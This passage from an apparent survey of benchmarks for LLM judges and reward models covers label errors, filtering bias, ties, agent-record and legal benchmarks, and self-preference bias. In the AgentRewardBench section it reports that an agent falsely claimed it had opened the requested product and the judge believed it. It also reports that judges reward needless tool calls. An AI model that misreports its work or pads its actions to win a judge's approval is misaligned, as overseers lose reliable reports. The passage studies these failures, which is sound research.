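Most randomly chosen items are too easy to separate good judges. In their study of the commercial judge JEV, Li and colleagues sorted 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval by how many of 13 other judges got them wrong. HaluEval tests whether a judge can tell if evidence supports an answer.

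| Other judges that were wrong | Items | JEV | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,286 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 1–2 | 639 | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| 3–5 | 359 | 71.9% | 85.0% |
| 6–9 | 255 | 40.8% | 56.1% |
| 10–13 | 311 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

GPT-6 leads by only 1.7 points overall, and nearly all of that comes from the 614 items that three to nine of the other judges got wrong. A benchmark of only those items would show the difference just as well for about an eighth of the labelling cost. The hardest items don't separate the two judges, and many of those items have questionable labels. The most useful pairs are therefore moderately hard, and a filter that keeps only the pairs every judge gets wrong will discard most of them.

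Zeng and colleagues make a similar case for LLMBar. Judges built on four different models scored about the same on three earlier collections of human preferences, but their scores differed widely on LLMBar's misleading pairs. Wrong labels in the earlier collections may explain part of this contrast. If a share π of the labels is wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the judges' errors, the measured gap between two judges is 1 − 2π times the true gap. With 20% wrong labels, a true gap of ten points would be measured as six.

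### Judges that share the filter's errors

Keeping only the pairs that one judge gets wrong lowers the scores of other judges that make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge used as the filter gets 200 of 1,000 pairs wrong, and those 200 become the benchmark. A second judge is wrong on 60% of the 200 and on 10% of the other 800, which makes 120 + 80 = 200 errors. Both judges are 80% accurate on the full set, but on the benchmark the second scores 40% and the filter judge scores zero. A third judge that is also 80% accurate, but whose errors are unrelated to the filter judge's, would still score 80%.

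More generally, if the filter judge and another judge both have an error rate *e*, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the other judge's score on the filtered set is

(1 − *e*)(1 − ρ).

In the example, *e* is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5 for the second judge. All three judges have the same accuracy on the full set, so their filtered scores differ only because of ρ.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in 18 language-understanding models (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*). They used an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removes the test items that most of the classifiers get right. When a tested model had the same pretrained base as the model used for filtering, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little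 or no room to fall.

Filtering also made the whole ranking unstable. On one dataset with three answer options, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and a few items could change a model's rank. These models were classifiers rather than judges, but the reasoning applies to any model that a benchmark marks right or wrong.

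A judge may also share the filter's errors because of its training data. Zeng and colleagues tested two reward models from AlpacaFarm, one trained on labels from people and the other on labels from language models. The models scored 70.0% and 68.0% respectively on LLMBar's natural pairs, but 38.1% and 17.9% on the Neighbor pairs, which had to pass a filter of four ChatGPT judges. The filter judges also came from AlpacaFarm, so the second reward model may have learned similar mistakes from its labels, although Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

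The simplest precaution is to leave the judges used to filter the pairs out of the ranking. Filtering with judges from several developers spreads the handicap more evenly, as Phang and colleagues suggest, but it costs more and doesn't fix doubtful labels.

### Wrong labels among the hard pairs

A judge can appear to fail a pair because its verdict is wrong or because the label is wrong. A filter that keeps only the pairs a judge appears to fail therefore also keeps mislabelled pairs. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and that the filter judge picks the better response 80% of the time. It fails 190 of the 950 correctly labelled pairs and appears to fail 40 of the 50 mislabelled ones, because its correct verdict contradicts the label. Of the 230 pairs in the filtered set, 40 (17%) are mislabelled, so a perfect judge would score only 83%.

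If π is the share of wrong labels at the start and *a* is the filter judge's true accuracy, the share of wrong labels after filtering is

π*a* / (π*a* + (1 − π)(1 − *a*)).

A more accurate filter judge raises the share of remaining pairs that are mislabelled, to half at 95% accuracy. Requiring several judges to fail also raises this share. If four independent judges with 80% accuracy all had to fail, about 22 of the 1,000 pairs would remain, and about 20 of them would be mislabelled. Real judges share many errors, so more of the truly hard pairs would remain than this calculation suggests.

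Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how wrong labels accumulate among the hard images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Later annotators had rechecked its 50,000 validation images and found that 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. The exact figures would not carry over to pairs, because an image classifier choosing from 1,000 classes seldom matches a wrong label by accident, whereas a judge choosing between two responses always matches the wrong label when it errs on a mislabelled pair.

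People therefore need to check the pairs thoroughly after filtering. For ImageNet-A, annotators selected clear images of single objects after filtering. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole, though the estimate rests on one annotator's judgements. ImageNet-Hard excludes 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet 32% of its images from ImageNet still have no correct label. Some wrong labels also remained in VL-RewardBench after a manual check.

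### What label audits found

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in four text benchmarks by running 114 models on them. They modelled the chance that a model of ability θ agrees with an item's label as

P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models agree with the label at about the rate *c* and the strongest at about the rate *d*. Land and Bikel flagged an item when its results fitted *d* = 0 better than *d* = 1, meaning that stronger models agreed with the label less often.

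The table shows the flagged items as a share of those left after removing items that nearly always got the same answer from every model.

| Benchmark | Flagged items | Subset with the highest share |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 4% | Chat (13%) |
| RM-Bench | 7% | Hard comparisons in chat (32%) |
| JudgeBench | 9% | Knowledge (14%) |
| RewardBench 2, without ties | 10% | Precise instructions (21%) |

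GPT-5.4 reviewed the labels and judged 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the others to be mislabelled or a matter of opinion. But GPT-5.4 may make the same errors as the models that produced the flags, and the method cannot distinguish a wrong label from a mistake that strong models share. For example, RM-Bench's chat answers contain the same planted errors in every style, but 15% of items are flagged in easy comparisons, 13% in normal ones and 32% in hard ones. Shortening may have removed the error from some answers, or strong models may prefer elaborate answers.

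In RewardBench's hard chat section, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, 10% of the items were flagged. This share is no higher than in the ordinary chat section, where no judge filtered the pairs, so the manual check of LLMBar seems to have kept wrong labels from accumulating.

Wrong labels can also raise the score of a model that has learned a benchmark's mistakes. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores highly on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the flagged preference labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. They could not check because the developers have not released the data.

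In the JEV study, Li and colleagues took 400 RewardBench pairs and all 350 JudgeBench pairs, and had people review every pair on which JEV or GPT-6 disagreed with the label. The reviewers did not see the labels or the judges' verdicts.

| Pairs that both judges got "wrong" | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer confirmed the label | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewer sided with the judges | 1 | 5 |
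| No decisive answer | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

In six of the ten undecided JudgeBench pairs, the reviewer found both responses acceptable. GPT-6's choice also differed from the label on nine JudgeBench pairs that JEV got right. The reviewer upheld the label on one of these, agreed with GPT-6's choice on another and left seven undecided. Only five of the 24 pairs that GPT-6 missed in total were clearly its own errors, so JudgeBench has very little room left to measure better judges.

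The review is too small and selective to estimate how many labels are wrong in either benchmark. It covered only disputed pairs and a few controls, and two of the seven JudgeBench controls also had no decisive answer. One member of the research team judged every pair. A language model made the second pass, which a second person had been meant to do, and one of the paper's authors settled the differences. On RewardBench, the person and the language model agreed on only 58% of the pairs.

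### Errors that all the judges share

Multimodal RewardBench 2 removes pairs on which its nine filter judges agree. This removes easy pairs, but also pairs that the judges agree on and get wrong. Filters such as VL-RewardBench's select pairs that judges get wrong, so they keep these shared errors. As a result, the same weakness can dominate one benchmark and be absent from another.

Suppose the filter drops half of all candidate pairs, and the judges' consensus is wrong on 10.5% of those, as in the check by Hu and colleagues. Suppose also that a judge that always follows the consensus scores 72% on the other half. That judge is right on about 81% of all candidates, so the benchmark understates its accuracy. But the filter also removes every pair on which nearly all the judges are wrong, about 5% of all candidates. Those errors matter most to anyone who relies on a panel of judges, because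 no vote among the judges would correct them. Labelling a random sample of the dropped pairs and reporting the results separately would show how common these errors are.

Shared errors are more likely when the judges are closely related. Three of the nine judges in this filter are GPT models, five are Google's Gemini and Gemma models, and one is a Qwen model. LLMBar's filter used a single model with four prompts. If the errors of *n* equally accurate judges have a correlation ρ with one another, their average vote is only as stable as that of

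*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8.

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues that even related judges are worth keeping if some labelled pairs are available to calibrate the panel, that is, to adjust its confidence to match how often it is right. Li measured log loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the panel gives to the labelled response. On JudgeBench, a panel of 38 judges had a lower log loss (0.0157) than nine judges from different families (0.0185) or the five most accurate judges (0.019). Li concludes that extra judges help least when the panel is already redundant.

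These figures are hard to believe. Whenever the panel gives the response labelled better a probability below 50%, the loss on that pair is more than ln 2, or 0.69. With an average loss of 0.0157, the panel can therefore be wrong on at most 2.3% of pairs. But it was right on only 73.9% of pairs before calibration, and rescaling its confidence should not reverse a quarter of its verdicts. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the labels had the same value in the data, for example 1 for "the chosen response is better", so the calibration step could learn the answer without using the judges' scores. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for large panels. Without calibration, the three most accurate judges were right on 80.3% of pairs, more than the full panel.

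Li's mathematical argument does not depend on that experiment. A new judge adds information only if its verdicts help predict the right answer beyond what the other judges' verdicts already predict. A judge that is right 30% of the time can be as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the panel can reverse the less accurate judge's verdicts. A near-copy of an existing judge adds almost nothing, however accurate it is.

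### Ties and disputed pairs

Dropping ties and disputed pairs raises measured human agreement, so the agreement rates for Multimodal RewardBench 2 and LLMBar are not comparable with the MT-Bench rate, which includes ties.

It also removes the pairs for which a judge should not pick a winner. Suppose people see a clear winner in 700 of 1,000 pairs and no difference in the other 300. Judge A always picks a response, while judge B can call a tie.

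| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 700 clear pairs | 595 (85%) | 560 (80%) |
| Correct on the 300 ties | 0 | 210 (70%) |
| Correct on all 1,000 pairs | 59.5% | 77.0% |

A benchmark without ties ranks A first, although B is right far more often on the full set. If developers choose judges by such scores, they will favour those that always pick a winner. When one of these judges supplies a training reward, it will prefer one of two equally good responses, and the trained model may learn whatever length, tone or position influenced the choice.

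Even good judges of speech seldom recognised a tie on ParaPairAudioBench, which suggests that recognising ties is a real weakness. RewardBench 2 has a ties subset, but judges never have to declare a tie in it. Li and colleagues had to leave that subset out of their tests because their judges could return only a single best answer.

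## Media, languages and tasks that are missing

Most judge benchmarks compare two short answers in English and give each pair a single label for all users. Newer benchmarks cover other languages, long conversations, agents' work and legal writing, though many of their labels are questionable.

### Combinations of media

The table sorts the main benchmarks by what the prompt contains and what the judge compares. "Well covered" means several sizeable benchmarks, while "thin" means one or two, or only small or specialised ones. A dash means that none of the main benchmarks tests the combination, though others, such as Judge Anything, may.

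| Prompt contains | Text | Images | Audio | Video | 3D objects | Mixed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Well covered | Well covered | Well covered for speech, thin for music and other sounds | Thin | Thin | Thin |
| Images | Well covered | Well covered (editing) | – | – | – | Thin |
| Audio | Thin | – | Thin | – | – | – |
| Video | Well covered | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3D objects | – | – | – | – | – | – |
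| Several media | Thin | – | – | – | – | – |

Most of the dashes in the table are for tasks where neither the prompt nor the response is text, such as editing a video or generating a soundtrack for one. Results from a neighbouring cell are a poor substitute. For example, Jin and colleagues found that a judge trained on text answers performed close to chance on generated images.

Judges' rankings can differ greatly even between text benchmarks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and some moved by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. A judge's rank on English questions is therefore a poor guide to its rank on other kinds of text.

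### Languages

*M-RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models in 23 languages. The models scored significantly higher in English than in the other languages, and higher in languages with more available data. Scores also rose with translation quality, so poor translations may explain some of the gap.

Zhou and colleagues, in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges on exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Each pair contained the correct option and a wrong one. When both were in the same language, judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap with English was largest in subjects such as psychology and business, and smallest in mathematics and engineering. Because the responses are just exam options, these differences may reflect how well a model answers the questions in each language more than how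 well it judges.

The second experiment paired an English answer with one in another language and told the judge to ignore the language. Zhou and colleagues measured the preference for English as

*E* = *A*₁ − *A*₂,

where *A*₁ is the judge's accuracy when the English answer is correct and *A*₂ its accuracy when the other answer is correct. A judge that scores 85% and 65% has an average of 75% and a preference for English of 20 points. A benchmark whose pairs are each in a single language cannot detect this preference.

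Most judges preferred the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results varied. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always leaned towards English, while M-Prometheus-14B, which was trained as a multilingual judge, almost always leaned towards the other language.

Judges may favor English answers because they prefer predictable text and English is more predictable to them. For M-Prometheus, predictability correlated only modestly with preference, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The language of the answer still mattered after Zhou and colleagues allowed for predictability, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. They caution that noise in their measure of predictability may exaggerate this remaining effect.

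### Long conversations

IF-RewardBench includes conversations but compares only the latest reply. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares whole conversations, each about a document on machine learning, biomedicine or finance. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in one turn. The seven types of flaw include contradicting an earlier answer, forgetting an instruction and failing to ask what an ambiguous question means.

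Both conversations in a pair put the assistant in the same difficult situation, but GPT-5.5 wrote them separately, so a judge cannot find the flaw by looking for the one passage that differs. In one pair, the user misunderstands a paper's contribution. Both assistants make the same three corrections, but one starts with a minor technical detail and makes the main point easy to miss.

A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. In a five-turn conversation, random guessing would succeed once in 70 attempts. Tang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model to rate judges and conversation pairs on the same scale. A judge succeeds half the time on a pair with the same rating as its own, and every 400 points of advantage multiply its odds of success by ten. The table applies this rule to the median ratings of two types of flaw, failing to ask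 for clarification (1525) and inventing an answer (849).

| Judge | Rating | Failure to ask for clarification | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 88% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

A judge may pick the right conversation and still score low because it misnames the flaw. The weakest judges called far too many flaws "evasion". But ignoring the type of flaw in the scoring hardly changed the ranking of judges (rank correlation 0.968).

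In RankJudge, GPT-5.5 benefits from having written the pairs. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept nearly the same order. In JudgeBench, a model was at a disadvantage on pairs it had written, because it had made the errors in them unintentionally. In RankJudge, the model adds each flaw deliberately, and may later recognise it because it matches the model's own idea of what such a flaw looks like.

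The labels are also less certain than the method suggests. Tang and colleagues checked a random 120 of the 703 pairs and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, though often only the type of flaw was in question. At that rate, about 83 of the other 583 pairs would have the same problem. The team removed the 17 and the 34 hardest of the remaining pairs, so roughly 50 or more doubtful pairs probably remain among the final 652.

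### Records of what agents did

Agents work through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. A judge of an agent's work reads a record of the agent's actions and their results, usually with the agent's commentary. The commentary may be false, so the judge has to check it against the results. An agent can also do damage on the way to the right result, for instance by ordering the wrong product before the right one.

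*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 records of agents attempting web tasks. Experts marked whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. Model judges assess each record separately and are scored mainly on precision, the share of records they judge successful that really are. The most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, reached 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the real successes.

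Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so it isn't comparable with pairwise accuracy. If 30% of the records were successes, GPT-4o's figures would mean that it wrongly passed about 15% of the failures. With the same error rates but only 10% successes, its precision would be about 37%, so developers who used GPT-4o to select training examples for a weak agent would collect mostly failures.

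Judges often accepted the agent's account even when it was wrong. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product in the first row but said it was the right one, and the judge agreed. Side effects were even harder to judge. When a judge built on GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time. These models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current judges.

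In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which has 1,171 pairs of records to compare. The pairs test planning, recovery from errors, refusal of harmful requests and what agents do when the available tools don't help. The table shows averages over all seven subsets and scores on four of them.

| Judge | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Refusal | Unhelpful tools |
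|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 69.2% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1% | 47.5% | 67.3% | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.7% |

The averages are almost the same, but the model that judges refusals best does worse than guessing on hard planning. There are only 51 refusal pairs, so GPT-5's score on them has a margin of error of about 10 points.

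Wang and colleagues found that judges tend to reward visible effort. The judges preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly, and gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. They also favoured an agent that completed the user's original request after the user had changed it.

Several judges scored below chance on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens. This result is probably based on few pairs, because the average record in each subset has fewer than 7,000 tokens. The labels come from language models, and the published human check includes the rate of agreement between two annotators but not how often they agreed with the labels.

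Other benchmarks cover tool calls and robot tasks. *ToolRM* (2025) pairs correct and incorrect tool calls, so the judge assesses one step at a time. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests whether vision-language models give the higher score to the robot that made more progress on a task. Accuracy ranged from 61.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 76.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B, and the judges least affected by paraphrasing were generally the most accurate.

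### Expert work

Legal writing seldom has an answer key, and crowdworkers cannot assess it reliably. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess responses to 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as revising a contract clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the responses with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. For each task, a lawyer either compared the responses in pairs or scored them with a rubric, a list of criteria written by legal experts.

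| Measure | Pairwise preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher intended quality won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with intended quality | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per assessment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations differ so much partly because they pool many judgements. Each task has about 17 preferences for each pair of quality levels. If each preference is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority preference is right about 93% of the time.

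Much of the preferences' advantage may come from length, because the better responses were usually longer. Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length for 300 further comparisons and estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance. Removing that share would lower the 66.9% to about 56%, close to the figure for rubrics. Length may also have helped the rubric scores, and longer legal work may sometimes be better because it covers more exceptions.

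*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, adds the objection that the instructions to Claude raised or lowered every aspect of quality together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture those differences, so JudgmentBench is weak evidence against rubrics in general. It is also a noisy test of judges, since a lawyer's preference matched the majority preference of the other lawyers only 66.2% of the time.

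Two benchmarks from 2026 share the name LegalRewardBench. The one in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge prefers responses that stick to the supplied legal passages. Its 1,220 pairs come from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Only half of the sets of passages include the one that answers the question.

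A response that declines to answer is better than one that attempts an answer when the passages don't contain it, and worse when they do. A judge therefore cannot succeed by always favouring the more cautious response, as it could on RewardBench 2's safety subset. If both responses attempt an answer that the passages support, the label depends first on faithfulness to the passages, then on correctness, then on completeness.

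Length can again distort the result, because a refusal is usually shorter than an answer. Training Ministral-8B on the original legal pairs increased its score only from 59.3% to 61.9%, but adding pairs rewritten to similar lengths raised it to 81.8%. A language model labelled the responses. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with labels from other models, 91.7% kept the same winner, but no lawyers checked the labels.

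People checked the labels in the other benchmark, *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,331 pairs in Chinese, covering tasks from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 86.9%, and reached 91.8% when it also saw a reference answer. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, scored 74.7%, slightly below the general-purpose Qwen3-8B at 75.7%. In a small recheck, two people agreed on 83.9% of pairs without ties, so differences between the top judges may partly reflect doubtful labels.

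### People who want different things

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can pick the response that suits a particular user. Each of the 2,830 pairs of responses comes with a question, the user's past questions and a list of what the user wants from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet the list and one to avoid meeting it.

Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, with an accuracy of 74.8% over all pairs. Ma and colleagues give the top score as 75.94%, but that is its result in one of three subject areas.

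The main test does not give the judges the user's history or wishes, so it cannot measure how well they use such information. The judges still beat chance, probably in part because the rejected responses were also worse in general. Human raters scored those responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower, on a five-point scale, for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Adding the user's history to the prompt lowered the judges' scores. When a separate model turned the history into a list of likely wishes, the scores recovered and often exceeded the original.

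The benchmark has one question per user, so it does not test whether a judge would reverse its choice for a different user. A single label cannot represent that difference between users. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. The majority label is A, so a judge that always picks A scores 100% although it is wrong for 40% of people. A model trained with this judge's choices as the reward will learn to give everyone A.

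A benchmark could instead record the share *q* of people who prefer A and give a judge that estimates this share as *p* a penalty of (*p* − *q*)². If *q* = 0.6, the penalty is 0 for an estimate of 0.6 and 0.16 for an estimate of 1. But the share alone does not show whether two groups have firm and opposite preferences or everyone has almost no preference. Asking the same people again would help to separate these cases. Knowing the user would help the judge much only in the first case.

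## Judging errors that go untested

A judge's accuracy shows how often it picked the labelled response, but not why it was wrong on the other pairs. Two judges may both score 80%, with one making errors because it favours long answers and the other because it overlooks constraints. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found such differences among four judges, three of which had a length bias, and warns that accuracy can hide these differences.

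A judge can also pick the right response for a bad reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user requests advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred response B, partly because response A never names the product and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3's explanation matched three of the expert's four reasons, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. A response with the same heading and advertisements over the limit could easily have misled it.

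To measure this, Wang and colleagues split experts' comments into three to seven specific reasons per pair. Each of 19 models then listed five reasons, and another model matched the two lists one to one. The best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer than o3, although their accuracy was similar.

Models can't get a perfect score when the expert gave six or seven reasons, and they get no credit for valid reasons that the expert left out. A stated reason also may not be what led to the verdict. But matching human reasons seems to help. A judge trained on both reasons and verdicts scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, 7 points more than one trained on verdicts alone.

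### Which errors the benchmarks can detect

The table lists eight known errors, the standard benchmarks that can detect them and the kind of separate test that isolates each one.

| Error | Standard benchmarks that can detect it | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | LLMBar, JudgeBench, Multimodal RewardBench 2 and others that use both orders | Two nearly identical answers in both orders |
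| Preference for length or formatting | RM-Bench, M-JudgeBench (length), LLMBar in part | The same content in several styles |
| Preference for the judge's own model | None | Equally wrong answers from the judge and another model |
| Ignoring the image | VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench 2, if run again without the images | Edits that make a false claim about the image true |
| Preference for louder speech | None | The same recording at two volumes |
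| Preference for one language | None, though M-RewardBench shows differences in accuracy between languages | Two answers in different languages |
| Missed constraint | IF-RewardBench, RewardBench 2 (precise instructions), LLMBar in part | One response with a single constraint broken |
| False preference between equals | ParaPairAudioBench, Omni-RewardBench with ties, RewardBench 2 (ties) | Pairs that people consider equal |

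Showing a judge the two responses in both orders reveals position bias only if researchers also report how often the verdict flips. JudgeBench takes both responses in a pair from one model, which keeps a judge's preference for its own model's responses from affecting scores but also makes that preference impossible to detect.

### Preference for a model's own answers

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or it may simply write better answers, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, so researchers need an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts "gold" judgements from the scores that a judge gives its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with known answers and finds that stronger models favour their own answers more, largely because those answers are better. Harmful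 preference remains, especially on questions that the judge itself answered badly.

Even that result has another possible explanation. A judge that could not answer a question may be unable to assess other answers to it, so it may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They compared the judge's wrong answer with a correct one, then replaced it with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The measure of bias is the average of

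Δ = *s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(other model's wrong answer),

where *s* is the probability that the judge prefers the wrong answer to the same correct one. If a judge gives its own wrong answers 60% on average and other models' wrong answers 45%, the bias is 15 points, not 60. On tasks without an answer key, an inferior answer takes the place of a wrong one.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. That figure matches a simple average over 50 experiments, each with one judge and one dataset. Sixteen of the experiments gave negative results, and counting those as zero raises the share to about 15%.

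The average also hides large differences between judges. The table shows some results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Judge | Average probability given to its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
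| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

The larger models still clearly preferred their own answers, though the evidence for the two largest comes from only 50 to 58 questions each. Because two wrong answers may not be equally plausible, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where both models had given the same wrong answer. The results were consistent but less precise. They also found that reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the bias and often increased it in Qwen models. By contrast, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had found that long reasoning reduced the bias.

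A judge may also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers from those families to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge saw its own answers. An answer scored 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 if the verdict changed with the order.

Comparing how one judge scores different families would be misleading. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16 points and the Yi judge showed no bias, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges scored the same family:

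| Family | Score from its own judge | Average score from the other three judges | Difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The average difference is 6.7 points, which probably understates the preference. The judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the responses changed, and each reversal gives both families half a point regardless of which family the judge favors. If the reversals were spread evenly, the difference on the remaining pairs would be about 6.7/0.446 = 15 points.

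Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to the judges in their own family's answers as in other families', and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This is only a correlation. The models are also old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

Not all judges favor their own answers. According to *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers on Arena-Hard ranged from 38% below to 90% above those given by other judges. As a precaution, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving a model family for judging and never testing its members. Some bias may remain, because different families are trained on much of the same text.

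### Repeatable verdicts that are wrong

Developers sometimes check a judge by running it several times on the same pairs. This detects random errors but not systematic ones, such as always picking the first response, because these produce the same verdict on every run.

Norman and colleagues tested this in their study of 21 judges, which produced about 541,000 verdicts. They ran 16 of the judges three to five times on the same items. They also measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favoured the first response, over both orders. Two judges were highly repeatable but clearly biased:

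| Judge | Repeatability on MT-Bench (maximum 1) | Position bias on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, but it got only 64.5% of JudgeBench pairs right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of just 0.2 points, so a judge's bias is hard to predict even from that of a closely related model.

High repeatability results partly from the settings. Norman and colleagues set the models to choose their most probable output, which leaves little room for variation. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at this setting but as few as 70% at a more random one.

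Position bias can also look smaller on easy pairs. Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench when the order was swapped and 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench, so developers need to test their chosen judge on pairs about as difficult as those it will evaluate.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared model judges' repeated scores with human ratings. GPT-2, a very small model, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions. Nine people and two model judges scored each response from 0 to 100, and the judges scored each one three times.

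| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average error | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points | 23.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate. Its overrating would not matter much for pairwise verdicts, since adding 23 points to every response's score leaves their order unchanged. Its low correlation with human scores is more serious because it means the judge often ranks responses differently from people. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, more than either did with the human scores, so agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right.

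The study is narrow because it used two small judges and responses from a model far weaker than those in use today. The human raters also agreed unusually closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The results show that a judge's repeatability can be a poor guide to its accuracy, but they don't show how often this is true of strong judges.

### Controlled edits

A more direct way to find out what a judge responds to is to change one thing at a time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, call this a test of construct validity, meaning whether a measure tracks the property it is supposed to track. They use two kinds of edit and measure

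*S* = share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that should not matter,

*R* = share of verdicts that change after an edit that should matter.

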